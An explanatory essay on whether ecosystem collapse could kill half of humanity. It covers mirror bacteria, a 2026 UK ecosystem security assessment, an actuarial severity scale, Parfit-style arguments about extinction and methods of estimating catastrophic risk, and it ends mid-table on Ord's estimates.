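Some writers use "runaway" for much less warming. Richards and colleagues apply it to 8°C or more by 2100. Kemp cites a basic model in which the sudden breakup of low clouds over the oceans adds about 8°C to the warming that triggered it. Warming on this scale would be disastrous for farming in most of the world, and heat alone would kill enormous numbers of people. But the oceans would remain, and some places that are very cold now would still be cool enough to live in. It is less certain that survivors could grow food on thin northern soils, especially if the fisheries had failed too.

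### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. No such organism exists, and one could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. Deforestation, overfishing and warming therefore cannot produce one. The danger is that people might create one.

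In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in existing organisms. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that living things recognise, attack and digest bacteria largely through molecules that fit together, and that many of these processes would fail against reversed molecules. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them, and most of the antibiotics that competing microbes produce might not work on them.

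Immune systems might fail for the same reason. Bacteria regularly enter the body through the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system usually clears them. But it might barely respond to mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed their host. Plants and invertebrates appear to have similar weaknesses. Infected animals could carry the bacteria from one ecosystem to another, and the bacteria would evolve as they spread.

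If this is right, mirror bacteria would be unusually dangerous to the last survivors. Smallpox depends on people to spread, so it becomes less of a threat as the population shrinks. Mirror bacteria living in soil and water could keep infecting people however few were left, and could also kill their crops and animals. They could therefore keep killing people as the population halved again and again, which anything that caused extinction would have to do.

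In their 2024 warning, Adamala and colleagues write that they cannot rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction" of plant and animal species, including humans, but they do not predict human extinction. A headline for Nield (2026), *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, goes further. Adamala and colleagues also think that countermeasures such as special antibiotics and resistant crops could give limited, local protection, though nobody could apply them to whole ecosystems. This protection would not prevent mass death, but it might prevent extinction if a protected group could keep producing what it needed for as long as the mirror bacteria remained.

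Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would spread at all. The biochemist Andrew Ellington told Scientific American that they would compete very badly with natural bacteria (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). One reason is that much of the food in nature also consists of molecules with a left or right form, many of which mirror bacteria could not use. Adamala and colleagues accept this disadvantage but reply that some nutrients have no handedness and that having few predators might make up for slower growth.

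A simple example shows what they disagree about. Suppose that a natural population of bacteria grows by 100% a day and loses the same number to predators and viruses, so that it stays level. If mirror bacteria grew half as fast but suffered only a tenth of the losses, their numbers would rise by

50% − 10% = 40% a day.

If they grew only a twentieth as fast, they would gain 5% a day but lose 10%, and so die out. Nobody has measured these rates, because the organism does not exist, and they would probably differ between environments. The warning is therefore a plausible argument from known biology that has not been tested directly.

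Both sides have time to investigate, since scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to 30 years, according to Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research institute RAND in November 2026. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules without making a living mirror organism. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a workshop, lists how to detect mirror life as an open technical question, and Nield has since reported on a possible method.

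The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) concludes that synthetic cells in general do not create fundamentally new kinds of risk. But it says that mirror life raises questions about detection, control and international coordination that existing rules are not designed to address. It gives the hypothetical example of a mirror microbe that absorbs carbon dioxide and stays biochemically isolated from nature because its molecules are incompatible with other life. Adamala and colleagues fear that the same incompatibility would help such a microbe spread.

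Most scientists who have spoken publicly seem to agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Two of the 38 who signed the warning wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating them had stopped. United Nations University has called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. But Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that prevention is proving harder than it sounds. Mirror molecules could be useful in medicine, so governments would have to decide which research to allow.

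The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some researchers think it is too early for alarms and moratoriums because nobody has yet shown that mirror life is feasible. The objection would be stronger if a ban meant giving up large benefits. Adamala and colleagues argue that the foreseeable benefits of mirror bacteria are limited and that scientists could achieve them in other ways. They want research on mirror molecules to continue.

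## How governments and actuaries rate mass mortality

Scenarios such as Kemp's describe how billions of people could die, but planners also need to know how many deaths to expect and how likely they are. The British government and the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a professional body whose members calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, have tried to rate the danger from failing ecosystems. The government's probabilities came without a death toll, and the actuaries published a scale of deaths but did not estimate how likely those deaths were.

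### The British assessment

The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems*, published on 20 January 2026, combines scientific research with expert judgement, though its authors stress that it is not a scientific report. It covers a reasonable worst case, the most severe scenario that planners judge plausible enough to prepare for. This scenario is meant to be worse than what will probably happen, and it helps the government decide how much to prepare.

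Officials consulted 81 biodiversity experts, who voted on which features of an ecosystem would affect Britain most. Seventy chose the scale of the impact, which covers changes that could affect more than about a billion people. Officials then picked six regions with at least three of the experts' top five features. These regions matter most to Britain, but they may not be the ones whose collapse would kill the most people.

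| Region | Collapse could start from | Time the change would take | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| South-East Asia: coral reefs | 2030 | 10 years | Medium |
| South-East Asia: mangroves | 2050 | Uncertain | Medium |
| Himalayas | 2030 | 50 to 1,000 years | Medium |
| Boreal (northern) forests, Russia | 2030 | 40 to 100 years | Low |
| Boreal forests, Canada | 2030 | 40 to 100 years | Low |
| Amazon rainforest | 2050 | 50 to 100 years | Low |
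| Congo Basin | 2050 | Uncertain | Low |

The government calls each of these collapses a "realistic possibility". British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale on which that phrase means a probability of about 40% to just under 50%, though in everyday English it could mean a remote chance.

Confidence is a separate matter from probability. It describes how far new evidence might change the estimate. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give each a 50% chance, but with low confidence, because one look at the league table could change the figure to 90%. The government attached a confidence rating to each of its seven main judgements:

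| Judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The decline and collapse of ecosystems threaten British security and prosperity | High |
| The ecosystems that matter most support major farming regions and the world's climate and water cycles | High |
| Every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse | High |
| Conflict, migration and competition between states are likely to follow | Moderate |
| All countries face these risks, and some are likely to act to secure their own food and water | Moderate |
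| Britain is unlikely to keep its food supply secure if countries compete for food, unless it prepares much better | Moderate |
| Some ecosystems could start to collapse from 2030 and others from 2050 | Low |

Officials judge that every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse if biodiversity loss continues at its current rate. They have high confidence that all of these ecosystems are degrading, but low confidence about when and how any of them would collapse.

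The dates are also hard to use. A 45% chance that the Amazon starts to collapse "from 2050" has no end date, so nobody can convert it into a risk per year or per century. It is also unclear whether the 45% is the overall chance or only the chance within the worst case. Even if the collapse began in 2050, it would take until at least 2100 to finish.

For the world's food supply, it matters a great deal whether several regions would fail together. If each of the six had a 45% chance of collapse and they were unrelated, the chance of losing all six would be

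0.45<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.8%.

If the ecosystems always collapsed together, the chance of all of them collapsing would be 45%. The government thinks simultaneous collapses are likely because the same pressures affect many ecosystems, so the chance should be well above 0.8%. The government gives no figure.

The published text also contains no estimate of worldwide deaths and no forecast of human extinction. It lists famine, pandemics and war among the dangers, but its figures for past harm mostly concern migration and trade. By some estimates, a fungal disease of coffee displaced 373,000 people in Central America. In 2010 Russia lost 17% of its wheat to heat, drought and fire, and banned exports, which raised food prices abroad.

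The judgement about Britain's food is also much milder than a forecast of famine. Britain imports 40% of its food. "Unlikely" on the government's scale means that an unprepared Britain would have a 25% to 35% chance of keeping its supply secure if countries competed for food. But "secure" means that everyone can always get enough safe and nutritious food, and a country can fall well short of that without anyone starving.

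### The delayed release and the debates in Parliament

According to Green Alliance's *Biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security* (2026), an environmental group's briefing for MPs, ministers released the government's assessment only under public pressure. The assessment gives a 2023 count of the planetary boundaries that humanity has crossed, with a note that newer research appeared after officials had drafted it. This suggests that publication was delayed, but doesn't show why.

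Several politicians believe that a fuller version of the report exists. Novara Media's *Zack Polanski Demands Full Release of Report Warning of Ecosystem Collapse* (2026) reports that the Green Party's leader wants the government to publish it without redactions. Liberal Democrat MP Roz Savage calls the public text "the heavily edited version" in *The government must hold a national briefing on climate and nature risks* (2026). Green Alliance has asked for the government's scenarios and impact modelling. If those include estimates of deaths, nobody outside government can check them.

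A different report, written by civil servants in 2024 and described by The Times, has added to the confusion. Hansard's *Global Biodiversity Loss and Ecosystem Collapse* (2026), from the official record of Parliament, shows that an MP asked about it in June and the environment minister, Mary Creagh, replied that she had not seen it. The document reportedly found a realistic possibility that Britain's food, water and natural ecosystems would be "at risk of collapse" by 2030. That finding is vague, because it gives a 40% to 50% chance of being at risk rather than of collapsing.

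Creagh also told MPs that the published assessment "does not make predictions or set policy". Novara Media said it predicts a national security crisis with war, pandemics and food shortages. Creagh is right that a worst case is not a forecast, but a 40% to 50% chance that reefs start to collapse from 2030 is a prediction in the ordinary sense, even if it depends on present trends continuing.

MPs debated the assessment on 3 September. In a better-known debate on 16 November, they discussed a petition asking the government to hold an emergency briefing on climate and nature. UK Parliament's *Hold a UK-wide briefing on climate and nature risks* records 138,849 signatures. Nathalie Seddon, a professor who supports the campaign, reports in *Why MPs want the public told the truth about climate and nature* that at least 75 MPs attended and many cited the assessment.

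Seddon mentions nearly 3,000 deaths, cited in the debate, from England's heatwaves of May and June. Heat caused those deaths, not the failure of an ecosystem. The bird charity RSPB's *130,000 voices spark nature and climate debate in Parliament* (2026) reports that the climate minister, Katie White, did not commit to a televised briefing but agreed to meet the campaigners.

### The actuaries' severity ladder

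The actuaries had published their scale a year earlier, in the *Planetary Solvency* report. Trust and colleagues wanted governments to manage risks to the planet as an insurer manages the risk of going bankrupt. They point out that society accepts only about a 1 in 200 chance that an insurer will fail in a year, but accepts far worse odds of missing its climate targets. To compare dangers, they borrowed the term "decimation" from Kemp's *Climate Endgame* and built a ladder with five steps:

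| Rating | Share of humanity killed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1% or more | Over 80 million |
| Severe | 5% or more | Over 400 million |
| Decimation | 10% or more | Over 800 million |
| Catastrophic | 25% or more | Over 2 billion |
| Extreme | 50% or more | Over 4 billion |

The ladder partly fills the gap that *Climate Endgame* left between losing a quarter of humanity and losing everyone. But its "extreme" step still covers any loss from half of humanity to all of it, so 4.2 billion deaths and human extinction get the same rating. Covid-19, which killed an estimated 7.1 million people, would have had to kill more than 11 times as many to reach even the lowest step, "limited".

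The shares and the totals match only while the world has about 8 billion people. If the population reaches 9.7 billion in 2050, as the United Nations has projected, 4 billion deaths would be 41% of humanity. That would rate as "extreme" by total deaths but "catastrophic" by share of the population.

### Four billion deaths at 3°C

Trust and colleagues rate deaths in one column of a table, and the other columns apply the same five ratings to economic loss, climate change, damage to nature and the breakdown of society. The "extreme" row includes warming of 3°C or more by 2050, the loss of at least half of the world's economic output, and over 4 billion deaths. Some people took that row as a forecast that 3°C of warming by 2050 would kill more than 4 billion people.

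The institute has since published a correction explaining that each column is a separate scale, so two entries in the same row share only a level of severity. It compares the table to hospital triage, where a very high temperature and a failing organ might both count as "critical" even if neither causes the other. It adds that the correction does not mean 3°C of warming would be safe.

The report's ratings for the present day show that the rows cannot be scenarios in which every listed outcome happens together. Trust and colleagues rate climate change as already "severe", and the "severe" row includes more than 400 million deaths. Yet they rate deaths so far as "limited", and even that is too high by their definition.

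Trust and colleagues rate "extreme" climate change before 2050 as "possible to likely", which on their scale means a 40% to 90% chance. Anyone who made the easy mistake of reading the row as a single scenario would conclude that there was about that chance of half of humanity dying within 25 years.

The rating is doubtful even for temperature. The report puts warming at about 1.3°C and its current pace at 0.26°C per decade. To reach 3°C by 2050, the world would have to warm about two and a half times as fast. The definition of "extreme" also includes a cascade of tipping points, which Trust and colleagues may have had in mind, but they don't explain how they reached their rating.

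Trust and colleagues think it "possible", meaning a 40% to 60% chance, that damage to nature will be "extreme" before 2050, with several critical ecosystem services breaking down. The British government gives slightly lower odds that some ecosystems will even start to collapse from 2030 or 2050. Trust and colleagues did no new scientific research for their ratings, so the government's more cautious judgement seems the better guide.

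The actuaries left mortality out when they plotted how each danger might develop by 2050, because there had been "very limited research" on how climate change, damage to nature and social breakdown could together kill people on a large scale. This does not fit well with the report's own principle that "a best estimate is better than no estimate at all". But leaving mortality out was probably wise, because people mistook a definition for a forecast and would surely have quoted a guess as a forecast too.

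### What the 2026 reports add

In April 2026 the institute published a follow-up report on nature, *Tipping into the wild unknown*, by Aled Jones and five colleagues. It reprints the table from the 2025 report but leaves out the note that the table is "not a prediction or central scenario". The follow-up does not plot deaths either.

Jones and colleagues give death tolls for several disasters of 2025, the highest an estimated 1,500 from heat in Europe, but their largest figures concern diseases that spread from animals to people. Clearing forests and trading in wildlife bring people into contact with new viruses, and the paper cites an estimate that between 631,000 and 827,000 undiscovered viruses could infect humans. It also cites an estimate that protecting forests, controlling the wildlife trade and watching for new infections would save 1.6 million lives a year. At that rate, 50 years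 without these measures would lead to 80 million avoidable deaths, the lowest step on the ladder. However, an annual average is a poor guide to pandemics, because most years have none and a single bad pandemic could kill more people than decades of smaller outbreaks.

Jones and colleagues go much further in their recommendations, writing that irreversible ecological collapse would lead to "almost certain societal and economic collapse". The British assessment, which they quote just before this, contains no such judgement. On the government's scale, "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95%. No local ecological collapse on record ended a society. A worldwide collapse would be far more dangerous, but their report has no model from which to derive that level of certainty.

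Jones and colleagues are more persuasive about why the numbers are missing. Climate modellers can build their work around carbon, but no single measure combines soil, insects, forests and fish. They suggest using changes in land use as a rough substitute, along with written scenarios, to avoid the "false confidence" that a precise-looking model could create. Scenarios are a sensible way to look for overlooked dangers, but they cannot show whether a collapse would kill 50 million people or 5 billion.

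The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* takes a wider view than either British body, because it ranks ecological collapse alongside other threats to the whole of humanity. It warns that most of the planet's ecosystems could collapse rapidly, but gives no estimate of deaths.

### What an estimate of losing half would need

The institute explains in its correction that a full assessment would have to cover how likely an impact is over a defined period and how climate, ecosystems, food, conflict and deaths are linked. A claim that ecosystem collapse could kill half of humanity also needs a baseline, a count of excess deaths and a range.

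The time period and the baseline matter because people die anyway. About 60 million people now die each year, so 4 billion will die over the next 67 years even if nothing goes wrong. The useful figure is therefore the number of excess deaths:

excess deaths = deaths that happen − deaths expected without the collapse.

The same total can also mean very different disasters, depending on how quickly people die. If 4.15 billion excess deaths happened in one year, the death rate would be about 70 times normal, and no government could bury the dead. Spread over 50 years, they would add 83 million deaths a year, more than doubling the normal number, but many states might still function. Over a century, the count means little because nearly everyone alive today will have died by then. A claim about that long a period should also estimate how many years of life people would lose.

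Excess deaths also have to be kept apart from lower births. A population that shrinks by 1% a year halves in *n* years, where

0.99<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.5, so *n* ≈ 69,

and this could happen because people had fewer children, without one extra death. Suppose the world were expected to have 9.7 billion people in 2050 but had only 5.2 billion. The shortfall would be 4.5 billion, which looks "extreme" on the actuaries' ladder. If 1.5 billion of those people had never been born, there would have been about 3 billion excess deaths, which is "catastrophic".

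Migration doesn't change the world's total population, but it can easily mislead anyone who adds up population losses country by country. Newfoundland and Labrador lost nearly a tenth of its population after cod stocks collapsed, mainly because people moved away.

An account of the causal path should include the size of each step from the failing ecosystem to the deaths. For starvation to kill half of humanity, harvests would have to fall by between 30% and 80%, depending on how people shared the remaining food. Anyone who claims that ecosystem collapse would kill that many people therefore has to explain which ecosystems would fail, how much food would be lost, and why people could not replace it in time.

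Finally, the claim needs a probability, and a range instead of a single number. Suppose a collapse had a 1% chance of killing 4 billion people, a 9% chance of killing 500 million and a 90% chance of killing 10 million. The average would be

0.01 × 4,000 + 0.09 × 500 + 0.9 × 10 = 94 million.

A newspaper could truthfully use the same estimate to report that the collapse "could kill 4 billion" or that experts "expect 94 million deaths". Readers need to see the whole range to know that both headlines come from one estimate.

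The supposed forecast of more than 4 billion deaths at 3°C by 2050 does badly on this list:

| What the claim needs | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Time period | An end date, 2050, which belongs to the temperature and not to the deaths |
| Baseline | None, although about 1.4 billion people will die by 2050 anyway |
| Excess deaths, apart from births and migration | No separation |
| Causal path | General links through food, water, disease and conflict, with no sizes |
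| Probability | None for the deaths |
| Range | None, only a lower limit |

Multiplying the British government's 45% probability that a forest starts to collapse by 4 billion deaths gives 1.8 billion, but that figure is meaningless because nobody has shown that the collapse would cause those deaths.

The famine model for nuclear war does much better, though it gives no probability for any of its wars. For ecosystems, Smith and colleagues' 2015 estimate of deaths from losing every pollinator comes closest. It also gives no probability, and the deaths it estimates per year are only about 0.02% of humanity.

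## Whether the death of everyone is worse than the death of most

The actuaries' scale gives the same rating to a disaster that kills half of humanity and one that kills everybody. The second is worse because twice as many people die, but philosophers disagree about whether it is roughly twice as bad or many thousands of times as bad. The answer affects how much effort should go into preventing each.

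### Parfit's three outcomes

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills 100%. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he thought most people would disagree. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If 1% of people survived and rebuilt, nearly all of human history could still lie ahead, whereas their deaths would end it. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could live on Earth over the next 10 million years.

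The argument has three premises. The first is that future lives count, so it is a loss if people who would have lived well never exist. The second is that survivors of the smaller disaster would have a good chance of recovering. Past population crashes support this, though less strongly for survivors of a ruined biosphere. The third is that the future would be good on the whole. Parfit did not think people had to care about the total amount of happiness to accept his conclusion. Those who care more about science, art and justice could agree with him, because the greatest achievements in all three probably lie ahead.

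By choosing 99%, Parfit made his case as hard as possible for himself. For a loss of half, it is much easier to make:

| Share killed in the smaller disaster | Deaths | Further deaths if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.15 billion | 4.15 billion |
| 80% | 6.64 billion | 1.66 billion |
| 99% | 8.22 billion | 83 million |

Someone who counts only deaths will think that going from no deaths to the death of 99% of people is 99 times as bad as going from 99% to 100%. If the first step kills half of all people and the second kills the rest, the two steps cause equal numbers of deaths, so even a slight concern for the future makes the second step worse.

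### How people judge the two gaps

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They asked 1,251 people in Britain to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. In the group given this plain version, 83% ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Only 23% chose the second.

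Four other groups saw altered versions. The team repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and repeated two of the versions with 196 Oxford students. The table gives the share who thought the gap between 80% and 100% was greater.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not tested |
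| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Any survivors recover, and a very long, very happy future follows | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly about the victims and neglect the long term. The last row suggests that many people who at first disagree with Parfit care about the future but don't assume it would be long and good. However, people read only in this version that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some may have been reacting to that loss rather than to the loss of future lives.

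The team also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. In the plain version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking chose the gap between 80% and 100%. The researchers recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and similar groups, so many probably already knew Parfit's argument. Members of the public who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to agree with him. That is mildly encouraging for his view, but a survey can't show which gap really is greater.

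### Whether people who never exist can lose anything

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist cannot be harmed. Torres explains the disagreement by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. If only the process matters, each death makes the disaster worse by about the same amount, including the last. The death of everyone is then about twice as bad as the death of half, and only about 1% worse than the death of 99%. If the state matters too, the last death worsens the disaster far more than any earlier one.

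Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defends a version of the person-affecting view in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She judges these reasons by contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She concludes that only the harms to existing people count, because someone who never exists cannot object to anything.

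Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, draw on Parfit's last paper to reply that existing can be good for a person even if never existing would not have been worse for them. Suppose a couple could have a child who would live in constant agony. The child's suffering is a reason not to have the child, even though no child would then exist to benefit from that decision. Beard and Kaczmarek think that a possible person's happiness can similarly be a reason to bring them into existence.

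Finneron-Burns objects that if never being born were an ordinary harm, everyday activities would be wrong, since almost anything people do prevents somebody from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that possible people's claims need not be as strong as those of people already alive. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much weaker those claims are. Parfit's conclusion could still hold even if they were much weaker, because he was comparing billions of lives with trillions.

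Slow disasters are also a problem for person-affecting views. The philosopher Jeff McMahan discusses carbon emissions that would cause billions of people to suffer hunger, disease and violent death a century from now. A better energy policy would change who met whom and when they had children, so most of those victims would never have existed. If their lives are still worth living, the emissions have not made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. McMahan writes that "no sane person" doubts there are moral reasons to avoid causing such conditions. Anyone who dismisses the lost future after extinction because nobody is worse off therefore needs another explanation of why it would be wrong to cause an ecosystem collapse that kills half of humanity a hundred years from now.

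The philosopher Simon Knutsson gives a reason to distrust strong feelings about extinction. He imagines a group whose descendants would all have good lives and would preserve a language and an area of nature. Most people might prefer the group to have children, but he thinks this is weak evidence that new happy lives are good in themselves, because people also care about beauty, species and languages. Similarly, in Parfit's example, most of the world's books and languages would survive the death of half of humanity, so part of what people find so terrible about extinction may be the loss of those things.

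### Putting present suffering first

Some people accept that extinction would be far worse than the death of half of humanity but still think that present suffering and injustice should come first. According to Torres, the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who agrees with Parfit, argues that saving lives in rich countries should take priority over saving lives in poor ones, other things being equal, because people in rich countries are better placed to protect the long-term future. Many readers will take that conclusion as a reason to doubt the argument's premises.

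The public seems to put present problems first. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that about two-thirds of American participants and 70% of Chinese participants thought human extinction within a century would be bad. But when 251 Americans ranked eight issues, they put reducing the risk of extinction sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. In another survey, a short course on multiplying probabilities by consequences did not change the priority participants gave to reducing that risk. The researchers think that concern for people who are suffering now may partly explain the low priority, though they did not test this thoroughly.

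If half of humanity died, the poorest people would probably starve first while richer people went on eating. That would be a terrible injustice, but it would not make the death of half worse than the death of all, because the same poor people would die in both cases. The injustice is more relevant to setting priorities, since a government that worried only about extinction might neglect a famine that was much more likely and that would kill the people with the least power to prevent it.

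### Doubts that the future would be good

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that Parfit became cautious about the third premise. In 2011 Parfit wrote that our descendants "might" make the future very good, which is much weaker than saying they will. Others are pessimists. David Benatar argues that human lives contain so much suffering that it would be better if there were no more people. Todd May thinks people torment animals so much, and are so likely to continue, that philosophers should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable.

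If the future would be bad on balance, Parfit's argument supports the opposite conclusion. The deaths would still be dreadful, but the end of humanity would also prevent a great deal of suffering. The death of half of humanity could then be worse than the death of everyone, because billions would die and the suffering would continue. Few people would accept this conclusion, and it depends on a forecast about thousands of years that nobody can make. Milder doubts about the future are harder to dismiss. Someone who thinks the future is only a little more likely to be good than bad should value it much less than Parfit did, but might still value it a great deal if it is long enough.

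### A 1% risk of losing half and a 0.1% risk of losing everyone

Suppose that one danger has a 1% chance of killing half of the world's 8.3 billion people, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing them all. The expected deaths are

0.01 × 4.15 billion = 41.5 million

0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million.

If only present lives count, the danger to half is five times worse. Now let *F* be the number of future lives that extinction would prevent. Suppose that each counts as much as a present life, that all would be good, and that humanity would recover from losing half without losing any of them. The danger of extinction is then worse if

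0.001 × (8.3 billion + *F*) > 41.5 million,

which means that *F* has to be more than 33.2 billion. That is four times the number of people alive today. If the population stayed at 8.3 billion and people lived for 80 years, about 104 million people would be born each year, and it would take 320 years to reach 33.2 billion.

Compared with the usual estimates of future lives, 33.2 billion is small. With Sagan's 500 trillion, the ranking would reverse even if a future life counted for only one fifteen-thousandth as much as a present one. Schubert and colleagues quote Nick Bostrom's figure of at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, which he considers conservative. With that many, the death of everyone would be about 1.2 million times worse than the death of 99%. Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham quotes a similar estimate of "something like a million times worse".

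These numbers assume that humanity would otherwise last a very long time. If it faced a constant extinction risk of 1 in 100 a year from other causes, it could expect to last only about another 100 years. That would add about 10 billion lives, too few to reverse the ranking. At 1 in 1,000 a year, it could expect about 1,000 years and 104 billion lives, enough to reverse it. The ranking reverses when the risk falls below about 1 in 320 a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a defence of giving priority to the far future, suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something, such as settlements in space, will secure humanity's long-term survival. Even a 5% chance of Sagan's 500 trillion lives would be worth 25 trillion, about 750 times the number needed.

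The threshold is higher if future lives might be bad. If there were a 60% chance that they would be good and a 40% chance that they would be equally bad, a future life would be worth, on average, a fifth as much as one certain to be good. Reversing the ranking would then take 166 billion future lives, or about 1,600 years of births. If the odds were even, the average value would be zero, and no number of future lives would reverse the ranking.

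### Collapse without recovery

A collapse from which humanity never recovered would be worse than mass death followed by recovery, but not as bad as extinction. People would still exist, but they would have lost much of what Parfit thought made survival so valuable. Suppose that 50 million farmers survived, their population stayed constant, and each person lived for 50 years. A million people would be born each year, or a trillion over a million years. If the population instead stayed at 8.3 billion and each person lived for 80 years, about 104 trillion people would be born in the same time. Measured by future lives, the collapse would be about 99% as bad as extinction, even though more than 100 times as many people as are alive today would still be born.

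On a person-affecting view, a collapse that killed everyone would be much closer to ordinary mass death in how bad it is, because descendants who never exist have no complaint. *Population Ethics*, a survey of the field, describes the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being, and critical-level theories, which count only well-being above a certain baseline. If survivors on ruined land lived below that baseline, their long history would add no value on a critical-level theory, and on some versions it would make the outcome worse.

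The possibility of such a collapse also changes the worked example, which assumed a full recovery. Let *k* be the share of future lives that humanity should expect to lose after half of it has died. The comparison is then between

0.01 × (4.15 billion + *kF*) and 0.001 × (8.3 billion + *F*).

If *k* is 5%, it takes 66.4 billion future lives to make the danger of extinction worse, twice as many as before. If *k* is 10% or more, the 1% risk of losing half is worse however long the future might be. A one-in-ten chance that the survivors would never recover, and that nearly all of humanity's future would be lost, would be enough to make *k* that high. Someone who fully accepts Parfit's argument could therefore have good reason to worry more about a likely collapse than about a much less likely extinction, especially if the collapse ruined the soils and fisheries that survivors would need to recover.

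## Ecosystem collapse compared with war, pandemics, asteroids and AI

It is hard to say which real dangers have, for example, a 1% chance of killing half of humanity or a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, because no recorded disaster has come close to killing half. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) found that no estimate of the risk of human extinction rested on a rigorous method. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. They found no single best method, and complained that researchers often cite poor estimates when better ones exist.

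### Putting a number on something that has never happened

The simplest method is to count how often something has happened and assume that it will keep happening at the same rate, which is called its base rate. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres wide and hit the Earth 66 million years ago. If such an impact happens once every 66 million years, the chance of one in any century is

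100 / 66,000,000 ≈ 1 in 660,000.

According to the review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), astronomers have used observations to work out the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and the chance that one of that size will hit the Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. The record for most other hazards is much less exact. For example, estimates of how often a volcano erupts on the scale of Toba range from once in 60,000 years to once in 6 million.

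A base rate is most useful for natural events with a long record. The record of past impacts shows how often asteroids hit the Earth, but not how often an impact kills everyone. As the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out, the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so nobody can calculate their probability from past events.

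Some researchers extrapolate from small disasters to large ones. They often assume a power law, in which the chance of an event that kills at least *x* people is proportional to

*x*<sup>−*a*</sup>.

Suppose a biological attack kills at least 1,000 people once every ten years. An attack that killed a billion would be a million times as large. It would happen once in 10 million years if *a* is 1, but once in 10,000 years if *a* is 0.5. A handful of small attacks isn't enough to estimate *a* precisely enough to distinguish between these rates, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for attacks that kill a billion people.

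Another kind of model breaks an unprecedented event into steps that have happened before and multiplies their probabilities. Two research teams did this for a pandemic that starts with an altered flu virus in a laboratory, multiplying the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that the safety measures then fail. Beard and colleagues report that the teams' answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million, although both used the same model. Such a model lets critics see where they disagree, but its answer is reliable only if the probabilities put into it are.

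Even careful models can leave a very wide range. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, cite an estimate that the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7% a year. Over a century, the low figure gives a 0.1% chance of war and the high one gives

1 − 0.93<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99.9%.

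Rowe and Beard rightly conclude that a risk that might be as high as 7% a year deserves a lot of attention. They warn that people may ignore it because the range is so wide that it looks as if nothing is known about the risk.

Where there is no record and no good model, estimates depend on judgement. An informed person can put a number on any risk, including ecosystem collapse, but nobody else can check how they got from the evidence to the number. Structured forecasting tries to reduce this problem by having several people make separate estimates, exchange reasons and revise their answers, which the organisers then combine. This cancels out some individual mistakes, but not those the whole group shares. Beard and colleagues want researchers to use such methods more.

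### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gives the best-known individual estimates of the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with people's | 1 in 10 |
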